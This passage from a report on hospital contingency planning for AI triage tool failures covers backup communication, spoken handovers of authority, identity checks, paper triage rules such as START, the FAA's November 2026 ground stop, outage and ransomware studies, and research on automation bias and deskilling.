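Suppose each of three successors answers 90% of the time when the phone network is working. If they miss calls independently, all three fail to answer with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so the hospital reaches someone 99.9% of the time. Now add a 5% chance that one network failure, perhaps the same one that disabled the AI tool, cuts off all three. The chance of reaching someone becomes

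0.95 × 0.999 ≈ 0.949,

or about 95%. The hospital would reach nobody in about 51 emergencies out of a thousand, where the simple calculation predicted one. A fourth successor on the same network raises the figure only from 94.9% to 95.0%. If one of the original three also has a radio, and it reaches them in 90% of network failures, the figure rises to

0.949 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.994.

The radio therefore helps far more than an extra name.

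A failure of this kind happened in Canada on 8 July 2022, when the telecoms company Rogers lost its own network for about 26 hours. The outage affected more than 12 million customers, according to the Government of Canada. Rogers employees relied on the company's own mobile and internet services, so they couldn't communicate effectively while trying to repair them (MobileSyrup, 2024). The company had to give staff SIM cards and send people to remote sites, according to iPhone in Canada's *CRTC Report Explains the ‘Catastrophic’ Rogers Outage from 2022* (2024). Rogers took about 14 hours to find the cause. This was an ordinary network failure, but an AI company whose engineers coordinate through their own model or cloud service could face the same problem.

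An alert sent at night may also fail to reach anyone on the list. Before the 2024 Paris Olympics, a hospital tested how many of its doctors would respond to an alert on a messaging app. *Ciltius, Altius, Fortius! Our Olympic games* reports that more than 80% responded by day and 3% at night, when people had silenced their phones. If three successors each had a 3% chance of noticing the message, the hospital would reach at least one of them less than 9% of the time. The doctors expected to need direct phone calls at night, though people who have silenced their phones may miss those as well.

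Few services seem to have planned for reaching staff when the internet or mobile service fails. *When disaster strikes*, a survey of 64 emergency primary care centres in Norway, found that about 81% gave duty staff a telephone list, but only 17% had plans that allowed for losing the internet or mobile service. About 60% would call their staff one by one. If the first two people don't answer and each call takes two minutes, the caller only gets to the third name after four minutes.

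FEMA tells federal agencies to rank four ways of making contact, from the usual one to a last resort. A hospital might list desk phone, mobile, satellite phone and handheld radio, in that order. The later methods work only if someone is listening, so the plan should tell successors when to turn their radios on, for example whenever their mobile has had no signal for ten minutes. FEMA also requires agencies to give emergency staff a card with a personal code that puts their landline calls ahead of others. Priority calling might have helped in Hawaii, where the lines were congested, but it can't get a call through a network that has stopped working. FEMA's directive gives agencies up to 12 hours to account for their emergency staff, so its timetable also needs shortening for a triage lead, who has only minutes.

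### Handing over step by step

Suppose the triage tool fails at 2 a.m. and the charge nurse turns to the printed list. She first identifies who holds decision authority, which is the senior emergency physician on duty, and then checks that he is present and qualified. He is in the building but is resuscitating a patient, so he counts as absent. The nurse goes to the next name, an intensive care physician who is free and has practised with the paper triage form.

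The nurse then states the transfer aloud and waits for an acknowledgement. The FAA's *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995) recommends a three-step exchange that is a good model for this. The agency introduced it after numerous accidents in which pilots misunderstood who was flying. The instructor tells the student "You have the flight controls", the student answers "I have the flight controls", and the instructor repeats the first sentence. The instructor should also look to see that the student has them. When control passes back, the student keeps flying until the instructor has taken over. The FAA calls the procedure proven but gives no figures. The exchange takes only a few seconds, so a hospital doesn't need much evidence to justify trying it.

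In the hospital, the nurse would say "You have triage", and the doctor would reply "I have triage". If the doctor doesn't reply, the nurse knows at once that the transfer hasn't happened. In Hawaii, a required reply might have revealed sooner that the officer told to cancel the alert wasn't acting. The wording should be the same on every ward, because temporary staff move between them. American naval pilots all use the word "controls" whatever aircraft they fly, according to Navy Flight Manuals' *Assuming Control Of The Aircraft*.

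The last steps are to tell everyone affected and log the time of the transfer. In the Incident Command System, which American emergency services use, the people to notify include agency headquarters, senior staff and everyone working on the incident. FEMA's *Lesson 7 Overview* adds that they should all be told exactly when the transfer takes effect. Staff can resolve contradictory orders much more easily if they know which one came from the person in charge at the time.

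The current incident commander should brief their replacement before handing over command, face to face if possible. *Transfer of Command*, a guide to the system, lists eleven subjects for this briefing, including what has happened, the current plan, the resources on order and the delegation of authority. According to Fire Engineering's *Transfer of Command*, the ideal steps are often partly or wholly impossible. A triage lead could start with a two-minute version covering who is waiting, which patients the tool ranked before it failed, which beds are free and what help is on the way.

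Both models depend on the outgoing person still being able to act. A pilot can keep flying until a colleague is ready, and a fire captain can explain the plan, but a failed triage tool can do neither. The delegation should therefore specify who runs triage until the doctor takes over. The charge nurse is the natural choice because she is already there and can collect the facts for the briefing while someone finds the doctor.

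### Checking identity during the same outage

Colleagues who know each other by sight need no further proof of identity. It is harder to confirm the identity of a temporary doctor, a specialist on the phone or an official from another agency. Staff would normally rely on a login, a badge reader or a staff directory, but the outage may have disabled all three. The times below are rough guesses, and a service should replace them with times it measures in a drill.

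| Check | What staff do | Added time | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed roster | Match a photo badge to tonight's list | 1 minute | Two people swapped shifts after printing |
| Call-back | Hang up and ring the number on the printed roster | 3 minutes | The phones are down |
| Sealed credentials | Open a locked envelope that holds an emergency login | 5 minutes | The password has expired, or the login server is down |
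| Two-person check | Ask a second qualified person to confirm the identity or the order | 1 minute in the same room, 10 if someone has to fetch them | Both people rely on the same wrong information |

A roster shows who is on duty, while sealed credentials only give someone access to a system. Hawaii's governor had the authority to tell the public that the alert was false, and a sealed copy of his password would have let him do so sooner. A two-person check works best when the second person has separate information.

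Even a short check can take too long. A call-back would have used up all three spare minutes in the earlier dispatch example. The dispatcher should send the ambulance first and check afterwards, since the ambulance can still turn back.

When an order can't be undone, whether to call back before obeying it depends on how likely the caller is to be an impostor. Suppose one caller in a thousand is an impostor, and obeying an impostor does 1,000 units of harm. Checking every caller then prevents an average of one unit of harm per call, so a three-minute call-back is worthwhile only if each minute of delay does less than a third of a unit of harm. Impostors are more likely if attackers caused the outage. If one caller in fifty is an impostor, the call-back prevents an average of 20 units and is worthwhile if each minute of delay does less than about 6.7 units of harm. Staff should therefore check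 more strictly when they suspect an attack, even though they will be in more of a hurry.

### When nobody takes charge, or two people do

When it is unclear which pilot has control of an aircraft, both may try to fly it or neither may, as the aviation magazine *Flying* points out. Both failures can also happen on the ground.

If everyone assumes that someone else has taken charge, nobody will. In Hawaii, each of the two supervisors seems to have left the day shift's drill to the other. A plan can prevent this by setting a default leader and a short deadline. If nobody has announced that they are triage lead within two minutes of the tool failing, the most senior qualified person in the department takes the role and says so aloud. If that person is the wrong choice, anyone higher on the list can relieve them with the same spoken exchange.

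If the nurse rings several successors at once to save time, two of them can accept and both take charge. The highest-ranked person on the list who is free to act then takes the role, and the other stands down. Similarly, a flight instructor who needs the aircraft back takes the controls and calmly announces it, and the student doesn't argue. But a ranking is useful only if it covers the situation at hand, as the divided command on Deepwater Horizon showed.

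A broken connection makes it harder to confirm who is in charge. Suppose two hospitals share one emergency blood store and one medical director, who works at the first hospital. When the link between them fails, the deputy at the second hospital can't reach the director and takes over. The director and the deputy are now both in charge, and both are following the rules. But neither can find out about the other, so they may promise the last units of blood to different patients.

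The hospitals can prevent this by limiting what a successor controls while the sites are out of contact. The deputy would run the second hospital, but the first would keep control of the shared store, except for a few units set aside in advance for the second. Some blood might then sit unused at one hospital while a patient at the other needs it, so the size of that reserve matters. When the link returns, the deputy and the director should compare their logs before either gives another order that affects both sites. The deputy should then hand command back aloud. Until then, staff who receive conflicting orders should follow the last person whose takeover they heard announced and acknowledged, unless the order is plainly dangerous.

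## Making urgent decisions without the AI system

Suppose an emergency department's AI triage tool has failed and a doctor has just taken over by saying "I have triage". Without the tool, the one nurse assessing patients can see 10 an hour instead of 20. Because 14 arrive each hour, the queue grows by four an hour however good the doctor's decisions are. The doctor therefore needs to reduce demand first, then protect the most urgent cases, gather the few facts that matter, decide, and check the result.

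Sending five ambulance patients an hour to other hospitals would cut arrivals to nine an hour, and the queue would start to shrink. Under the sample delegation described earlier, the triage lead isn't allowed to close the department to ambulances, so the lead should phone the medical director early. The lead can call in two extra nurses without asking anyone, but they may take 40 minutes to arrive. *Hospital Preparedness for Unplanned Information Technology Downtime Events* (2018), a planning guide from Massachusetts General Hospital's Center for Disaster Medicine, recommends both measures: adding staff, and reducing clinical services if the hospital still can't keep up.

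Meanwhile, someone should walk through the waiting room and pick out anyone who looks seriously ill. This takes a few seconds per patient, and it keeps a person who is struggling to breathe from waiting behind someone with a sprained wrist.

A fact is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. A doctor who would give antibiotics whatever a 40-minute blood test shows shouldn't wait for the result. The doctor should still ask about a penicillin allergy, because asking takes ten seconds and the answer could change the choice of drug. After deciding, the doctor should say what they expect to happen and by when, for example that the patient's blood pressure should rise within 15 minutes. If it doesn't, the doctor needs to reconsider.

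The order is a default, not a rule. Someone who is choking needs help before anyone phones the medical director.

### The US ground stop of 13 November 2026

Air traffic controllers can't pause aircraft in flight, but they can stop more from taking off. The FAA did this across the whole United States on 13 November 2026 because of a telecommunications fault, not an AI failure.

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, the fault spread instability across 17 of the FAA's 22 en route control centres, according to Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026). ABC News' *Nationwide ground stop lifted after more than 4 hours* (2026) reports that the FAA ordered a halt to departures at 3:54, with 3,500 planes in the air, and lifted the ground stop at 8:15. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* describes the order as a precaution.

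The network had been overloaded by its own messages. The FAA counted roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and traced them to radar equipment in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas. The contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router at El Dorado, and the network became stable once the company blocked both sites. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent switch from copper wire to fibre had made worse. The router's maker told reporters that the device had worked as the installer configured it. On 1 December the head of the FAA told Congress that the cause was a new router on a flawed fibre-optic line, according to Associated Press' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026).

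Many people suspected AI because the FAA was rolling out SMART, an $875 million system that predicts problems in the airspace, at the time. Ortutay and Funk (2026) report in *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* that officials and the system's developer both ruled it out. SMART also only makes recommendations, which the FAA's command center passes to controllers.

A rough calculation shows why the FAA needed to act quickly. If an average flight lasts two hours, 3,500 aircraft in the air means about 1,750 take-offs an hour. About 700 aircraft would therefore have taken off in the 24 minutes between the first instability and the order. Once departures stopped, about half the traffic would have landed within an hour, leaving controllers with far fewer aircraft to track on unreliable equipment.

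If controllers can't talk to pilots who are already flying, the pilots follow their filed routes so that controllers can predict where each aircraft will go, as the aviation commentator John Nance explained in ABC News' *FAA issues rare nationwide ground stop; no indication of 'nefarious attack'* (2026). A hospital could prepare similarly by agreeing which treatments continue unchanged when a tool fails, so that the triage lead has to think only about new patients.

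The disruption continued after the stop ended because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places. On Sunday, JetBlue cancelled 28% of its flights and American Airlines 22%, according to Ryan (2026), in *Ground Stop Could Cost Airlines $345 Million*. The research firm Bernstein estimated that $345 million as the pretax loss to the four largest US airlines, with an 80% chance that the true loss is between about $270 million and $430 million. WHMI's *Nationwide Ground Stop Cost Travelers Nearly $2 Billion* gives a separate estimate for delays and cancellations from Friday to Monday. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights but cautioned that the stop didn't directly cause them all. Ryan's count, from flight-tracking data up to Monday morning, is more than 18,500.

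The FAA may still have been right to stop departures. Flying a normal Friday schedule with unstable radar could have led to a collision, and nobody knew at 3:54 how long the fault would last. But cutting demand causes harm that outlasts the emergency, as it did here. A regional stop would probably have been too small because most control centres were affected, but a hospital that has lost one tool can often turn away only the patients who need it.

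### How experienced people decide quickly

People in emergencies seldom use the textbook method of listing the options, scoring each one and picking the best. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1986), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 experienced fire commanders and examined 156 of their decisions. In about 80% of those decisions, the commander recognised a familiar kind of situation and acted on that recognition instead of comparing options.

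A fire commander making what Klein calls a recognition-primed decision notices a few cues, such as the colour of the smoke, recognises the type of fire, and recalls the usual response. The commander imagines carrying it out in that particular building and goes ahead if nothing seems likely to go wrong. Otherwise, the commander adjusts the response or considers the next one that comes to mind. The aim is to find an action that works, which takes less time than finding the best one.

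Recognising a situation also creates expectations, which people can use to check whether they have read it correctly. Klein describes a lieutenant whose crew sprayed water on what looked like a small kitchen fire. The fire didn't respond, and the living room was hotter and quieter than it should have been. He couldn't explain this, but he ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he hadn't known about.

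A weakness of the interviews is that people don't remember their own thinking perfectly, especially once they know how things turned out. The study describes how commanders decided, but it doesn't measure how often they were right.

Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his research on errors of judgement, expected to disagree about when to trust this kind of intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they settled on two conditions. The situation must contain reliable cues to what will happen next, and the person must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Experienced nurses in intensive care for newborns can meet both conditions, and some could spot a dangerous infection before blood tests detected it. People who pick stocks or forecast politics generally can't meet the first condition, however long they practise. Kahneman and Klein also warned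 that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition holds.

A doctor can meet the conditions for reliable intuition in some decisions and not in others. An emergency physician learns within minutes whether a patient who looked close to collapse really was, but may never hear what happened to a patient with vague symptoms who went home. When a triage tool fails, the physician's instincts are therefore more trustworthy in the first case than in the second. The physician may also have had little feedback on unaided judgement after years of seeing the tool's answer first.

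### The START triage rules

Where experience is thin, a short decision tree can help. It asks a few questions in a fixed order, and most answers lead straight to a decision. START, which stands for Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment, is a widely used example. A hospital and a fire department in Newport Beach, California, developed it in the 1980s for accidents with many injured people. A rescuer needs less than a minute per patient:

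1. Ask everyone who can walk to go to a set place. Tag them "minor".
2. Check whether each remaining patient is breathing. If not, open the airway. Tag the patient "immediate" if breathing starts and "dead or dying" if it doesn't.
3. Count the breaths of patients who were already breathing. Tag anyone above 30 a minute "immediate".
4. Feel for a pulse at the wrist. Tag anyone without one "immediate".
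5. Ask the patient to do something simple, such as squeeze a hand. Tag those who can't "immediate" and those who can "delayed".

For example, a woman with a broken thigh can't walk, but she takes 24 breaths a minute, has a pulse at the wrist and squeezes the rescuer's hand, so the rescuer tags her "delayed" after all five steps. The man next to her is taking 34 breaths a minute, so the rescuer tags him "immediate" at step 3 and moves on without checking his pulse.

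Kahn and colleagues tested the triage rules against a real train crash in *Does START Triage Work?* (2009). They reviewed the hospital records of 148 injured people and used each patient's outcome to determine which tag would have been right.

| Tag | Patients who got it | Patients who should have |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 22 | 2 |
| Delayed | 68 | 26 |
| Minor | 58 | 120 |

The START tag was right for 66 patients, too urgent for 79 and not urgent enough for three. Both patients who needed immediate care got "immediate" tags, but so did 20 who didn't need it. This kind of error is safe when there are plenty of ambulances. If there had been only four, and crews had chosen at random among the 22 patients with "immediate" tags, the chance that both of the sickest patients were among the first four would have been (4 × 3) / (22 × 21), or about 2.6%. Real crews would look for the sickest,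 but START doesn't rank patients with the same tag.

One crash with two critically injured survivors is too little evidence to judge how accurate the rules are. In *METASTART* (2022), Franc and colleagues combined 32 studies and found that START tagged about 73% of patients correctly, 14% as too urgent and 10% as not urgent enough. They concluded that it isn't accurate enough to be a reliable tool. Many of the studies used drills or simulated patients, so the figures could differ in real disasters. Other critics, including Sacco and colleagues in 2005, object that START ignores how many ambulances and beds are available and how quickly each patient is likely to get worse.

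A bigger problem for a hospital that has lost its AI triage tool is that START is for injuries. Step 1 would tag a man having a heart attack "minor" if he could walk into the department. Emergency departments need rules for illness too. Many in the US use the Emergency Severity Index, in which a nurse sorts patients into five levels by how sick they are and how much treatment they will probably need. Sax and colleagues (2023) examined 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian emergency departments and judged that nurses had chosen the wrong level in about a third of them. Most of these errors made the patient seem too urgent, and only 3.3% of all visits got too low a level. But nurses using the index identified only about 66% of the patients who turned out to be seriously ill. These nurses were working under normal conditions, so a hospital shouldn't expect its fallback to do better during an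 outage.

A simple decision tree can match a more complicated tool. In the 1990s Green and Mehr studied a Michigan hospital where doctors sent about 90% of patients with suspected heart trouble to the coronary care unit, many of them needlessly. The researchers gave the doctors a chart of probabilities and a calculator, then took both away. According to Gerd Gigerenzer's *Gut Feelings* (2007), the doctors' decisions improved with the chart and stayed better without it, apparently because they had learned which signs to look for. Green and Mehr turned those signs into a three-question tree, which did better than both the doctors' earlier judgement and the chart. The sample was small and came from one hospital, but the result suggests that a hospital should ask the supplier of an AI tool which few inputs matter most, and build the paper version around them.

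### What happens to patients when hospital systems fail

Most evidence on how patients fare comes from ordinary computer failures and cyberattacks. On 19 July 2024 a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, and staff had to repair each machine by hand. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured the effect on American hospitals from outside. They were already scanning hospitals' internet addresses every few hours to detect ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand payment.

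Researchers detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. Of the 1,098 services that failed, they classed 239 as patient-facing, including systems for viewing medical images, patient records and fetal monitoring. Another 169 supported operations, such as staff rosters. More than half either had no bearing on care or were services the researchers couldn't identify. Of the 553 hospitals whose outages showed up in the address scans, about 58% recovered within six hours and about 8% took more than 48 hours.

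The researchers counted services, not injured patients, and a service that doesn't respond to a scan may still work inside the hospital. All the hospitals used records software from one company, Epic. The scans were two and a half to three hours apart, so the timing of outages is imprecise. CrowdStrike objected, in a statement to *Wired*, that nobody had checked whether the affected networks ran its software. The criticism is fair, but failures of one kind of connection to patient records rose sharply, from an average of six a day in the previous two weeks to 128 on the day of the update.

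Research on ransomware comes closer to measuring harm. In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay linked attacks on American hospitals to insurance claims from Medicare, which mainly covers people aged 65 and over. Hospitals treated roughly a fifth fewer patients in the first week of an attack. To compare death rates, the researchers focused on patients who were already in hospital when the attack began, because hospitals that turn ambulances away end up with a different mix of patients. About three in 100 hospitalised Medicare patients normally die in hospital, and during an attack about four did. The researchers estimated that attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. The estimate leaves out younger patients and anyone harmed because the nearest hospital had turned them away.

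When a hospital diverts ambulances, neighbouring hospitals have to take the patients. Dameff and colleagues (2023) studied two emergency departments near a San Diego hospital group that ransomware disabled in May 2021. The attack did not hit either department, but their daily visits rose by about 15% and the median time in the waiting room rose from 21 minutes to 31. A hospital should therefore warn its neighbours before diverting ambulances, particularly if they use the same AI tool and may have lost it too.

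Pham and colleagues (2024) studied cardiac arrests at the same neighbouring hospitals. Among people whose hearts had stopped before they reached hospital, survival with good brain function fell from 40% (two of five patients) before the attack to 4.5% (one of 22) during it, then recovered to 41.2% (seven of 17). Two more such survivors during the attack would have tripled the rate for that period. The study is a reason to investigate further, but it can't give a reliable estimate of the harm.

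These findings probably overstate what happens when a hospital loses one AI tool. Ransomware can take away records, laboratory results, scans and email all at once, whereas a doctor who has lost only a sepsis tool can still read the chart and order blood tests. Ransomware outages also last much longer. Downtime after a successful attack averages more than 24 days, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, while the connections to patient records in the CrowdStrike study were down for a median of about five hours.

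But losing a single service can cause serious harm. In June 2024 ransomware hit Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals. King's College Hospital later confirmed that a patient had died during the disruption, and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors. Losing an AI tool that controls how fast patients get results could do as much harm. The outage studies cover failures that staff could see, so we can learn little from them about silent degradation. There seems to be no published study of deaths during the loss of a clinical AI tool alone. Until there is one, hospitals can treat the ransomware figures as a warning about badly prepared staff, but not as a forecast of deaths from losing an AI tool.

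### Preparing forms, data and thresholds

The MGH Center for Disaster Medicine suggests that every new computer tool that protects patients should go to a planning committee, which develops and tests a procedure for working without it. The committee should include IT experts, emergency managers and people who run clinical departments. This matters for AI because a hospital that has had no serious outage since it last added a tool may not realise how much it now depends on that tool.

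Paper forms should follow the normal screens as closely as possible, so that staff don't have to learn a new layout during an emergency. When a triage tool fails, staff have to make the triage judgement themselves, so the form should contain the decision tree, the criteria that let nurses start treatment, and a space for the time of each decision. A form that replaces a calculator for children's doses should contain a table of doses by weight.

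Staff also need recent data they can reach without the network. Parkview Health's read-only copy of its records, described earlier, is one way to provide this. A cheaper way is to print a one-page list for each ward every four hours, showing each patient's allergies, current drugs, latest results and last ranking from the AI tool. The ranking needs a timestamp, because a patient who was stable at midnight may not be stable at 3:45 a.m.

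*When Healthcare Systems Go Dark*, from the American patient safety organisation ECRI, advises hospitals to define in advance the roles of clinical leaders, IT, communications and executives, and a clear route for escalating decisions. In a small department at night, this could mean one person decides, another keeps the log and a third carries messages. Keeping the log should be a separate job because a doctor who is ranking patients will forget to write things down.

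In a talk covered by AuntMinnie's *ARRS* (2026), Ellen Sun, a radiologist at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, suggested that such a log list each scan, who read it, any critical finding, and when the radiologist told the doctor who ordered the scan. She recommended messaging through Microsoft Teams or WhatsApp, which is quick but won't work if the outage has also cut the internet connection. She also cited a 2015 study in which about 30% of unplanned radiology outages lasted 12 hours or more, so the plan has to work across at least one change of shift.

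A threshold turns a difficult judgement into a rule that staff can rehearse. In the department described at the start of this section, a nurse needs six minutes per patient and the queue grows by four people an hour. If nobody should wait more than 30 minutes for a first assessment, the queue can't exceed five people. If diversion takes half an hour to work, because ambulances already on the road keep coming, the queue will grow by two in that time, so the triage lead should ask for diversion when three people are waiting. Without this calculation, the lead might wait until the room looked full, which would be too late.

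Staff who use an AI tool every day don't know how long they take without it, so those times have to be measured in a rehearsal. ECRI recommends including partial failures and long outages in exercises. Losing an AI tool while everything else works is a partial failure, and a hospital that rehearses only for a total outage may never practise for it.

### Returning authority to normal

The AI system may come back online during the emergency. Someone then has to check whether it has the information it needs, in addition to the usual checks by a technician and a user. A sepsis tool that reads a patient's chart at 5 a.m. may find no blood pressure readings since 2 a.m., because nurses wrote them on paper during the outage. Depending on its design, the tool could use the old readings or treat the gap as a sign that nothing was wrong.

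Entering the records from the missing hours takes time. Forty patients with 12 paper entries each make 480 entries, which at one minute per entry is eight hours of work, or two hours for four people. They should begin with whatever could cause harm soon, which means drugs and allergies, followed by critical results and recent vital signs, and then everything else. For example, if a nurse gave a painkiller at 3:10 and nobody has entered it, the computer may prompt a colleague to give it again at 4:00. Each entry needs two times, one for when the event happened and one for when someone typed it in. Otherwise staff could mistake a reading from 2:30 for the patient's current condition. A second person should check the drug entries against the paper, and the hospital should keep the paper.

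The department can start using the tool again before all 480 entries are complete. It can begin with patients who arrive after the repair, because their records have no gap, and add each of the others once someone has completed their record. Staff need an on-screen mark for patients the tool doesn't yet cover. The hospital should also resume accepting diverted ambulances in stages, because taking them all at once could overload staff who are still typing.

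Once the tool is restored, its output will eventually conflict with a decision someone made without it. Suppose the triage lead examined a man at 3 a.m. and ranked him as low priority, and two hours later the tool ranks him as urgent. Neither ranking should automatically override the other, because the tool may have newer results than the lead had, or it may be missing half the man's chart.

A sensible rule is that a clinician should look at a patient straight away if the tool ranks them as more urgent than the human did. If the tool ranks them as less urgent, the human decision should stand until the next planned assessment. If each extra examination takes five minutes and one in 20 of these higher rankings is correct, the department uses 100 minutes of staff time for each patient it catches. That is a good use of time if the patient would otherwise have died, but a poor one if staff are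 still overwhelmed. The clinician should examine the patient before reading the tool's explanation, to avoid simply agreeing with it.

Treatment already under way needs more protection. A surgeon who has started an operation should not stop halfway because of a new recommendation to wait. The software should never automatically cancel orders given during the outage. They should stay in force until a named clinician changes them, even after the triage lead's temporary authority has ended.

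The lead's authority should end with an explicit handover. The lead tells the person who normally runs the department which patients are still waiting, which decisions need review and where the tool and the staff disagree. The two then follow the same steps as at the takeover, with a spoken exchange, an announcement and a log entry. Once the patients' outcomes are known, the department can compare them with what the tool and the staff each judged in the cases where they disagreed. If it used the tool's answers as the standard instead, every disagreement would count as a human error.

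## Over-reliance on automated recommendations

Every fallback plan described so far needs a person who can still do the work. Using an AI tool every day can leave that person less able to take over. The table shows how this can happen with a sepsis warning tool.

| What goes wrong | Example | When it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Following wrong advice | A nurse gives fluids because of an alert, although the patient's kidneys can't cope with them | While the tool is running |
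| Missing what the tool didn't flag | A nurse doesn't look closely at a feverish patient because no alert has appeared | While the tool is running, or after it has failed without anyone noticing |
| Losing track of the situation | A doctor has worked from the tool's list all night and doesn't know which patients are getting worse | Mainly in the first minutes after the tool stops |
| Deskilling | A doctor can no longer recognise early sepsis unaided | Mainly after the tool stops |

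Automation bias includes following a tool's wrong advice and missing problems the tool didn't flag. It makes it especially dangerous when a tool degrades without warning, because people keep accepting its answers, much as FirstEnergy's operator trusted the absence of alarms in 2003.

People can lose track of a situation within a single shift, but a good briefing can correct that in minutes. Deskilling, the loss of the ability to do a task unaided, usually takes longer to develop, and a briefing can't reverse it. It also does some harm before any outage, because a doctor who can't do a task well will struggle to notice when the tool has done it badly.

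### Early experiments on automation

Psychologists studied these problems in simulated cockpits and control rooms long before today's AI. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to fly a simulated aircraft. Some had an automated aid that announced events needing a response, and the others had only the gauges. The researchers told the students that the aid was very reliable but that the gauges were always right.

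Students who had an automated aid responded to only 59% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 97% for students working from the gauges alone. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the aid about 65% of the time. The students were beginners with nothing at stake, but related experiments with professional pilots found similar errors.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris studied how people perform when automation fails. Participants worked on a simulated navigation task for drivers with an expert system, an early kind of AI that follows written rules. Some made every decision themselves, some received recommendations, and some only watched the system decide. When the system failed, those who had only watched took longer to make a decision. They had seen the relevant information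 but understood less of what it meant, which the researchers attributed mainly to the change from active work to passive watching. In the earlier dispatch example, rebuilding the picture would therefore take longer.

More automation seems to make failures worse. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, 2014) combined 18 experiments and found that as automation increased, people performed better and had less work while the system ran normally, but understood the situation less well and performed worse when it failed. These losses were most likely once a system chose the action as well as analysing information. A sepsis tool that highlights a falling blood pressure should therefore leave nurses better prepared for an outage than one that tells them to start fluids, though the second tool probably saves more time on an ordinary day.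 The experiments took place in laboratories with older systems, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in a modern hospital.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians saw the model's original recommendations, while the other half saw versions in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

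Physicians given unaltered AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half the cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the gap would average about 28 points in the affected cases. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

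The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that made this comparison. Correct advice helped them greatly, but incorrect advice reduced their accuracy to well below its starting level. The effect with a better model is also hard to predict. The trial included errors in half the cases, far more than a hospital would tolerate, so it exaggerates how often doctors meet bad advice. But a doctor who has seen 200 correct answers in a row may be even less likely to question the next one.

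In an earlier experiment, Dratsch and colleagues deliberately built trust in this way. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly, as reported in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning.

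| Radiologist's experience | Suggestion was right | Suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as beginners to get the right answer when the automated suggestion was wrong, but experience made hardly any difference when it was right. This matters at night, when the doctor on duty is often a junior one. A hospital that looked only at results on ordinary days might conclude that it no longer needed its most experienced radiologists.

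The physicians in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, but emergency staff may have only seconds. Warner, Stucky and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Transaction*, argue that research from calmer settings may not carry over to an operating theatre, where a critical event can leave no time to reflect or consult. An anaesthetist knows what to do about a blood oxygen reading of 88%, but a predicted risk of 0.73 is much harder to check because it concerns something that hasn't happened yet. Warner and colleagues also point out that most studies measure trust in a single session, though it may grow or shrink over hundreds of cases.

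### The Polish colonoscopy study

Some of the best-known evidence on what happens after doctors get used to AI comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors use it to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Colonoscopy is seldom an emergency procedure, but it has a standard measure of a doctor's performance, the adenoma detection rate. This is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

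*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors performed without AI once they had become used to it. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen during a colonoscopy. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial, so the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from roughly three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, done on days when it was off. It excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, to give the doctors time to learn the software.

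The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate fell for most of the 19 doctors, who had an average of 27.6 years' experience and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Although the centres were in a randomised trial, this comparison wasn't randomised. The trial randomised which days had AI, but every doctor was exposed to it, so no group of doctors went through the same winter without it. Anything else that changed between autumn and winter could have caused the drop.

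The patients examined after AI was introduced were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age group and sex. They didn't know why more than a third of the patients had been examined, and the reason can greatly affect the detection rate. In later Norwegian data, doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients having follow-up checks but in only 30% of those with symptoms. But if the Polish patients were similar, the share examined for symptoms rather than follow-up would have had to rise by more than 20 percentage points to explain a six-point drop, which seems unlikely.

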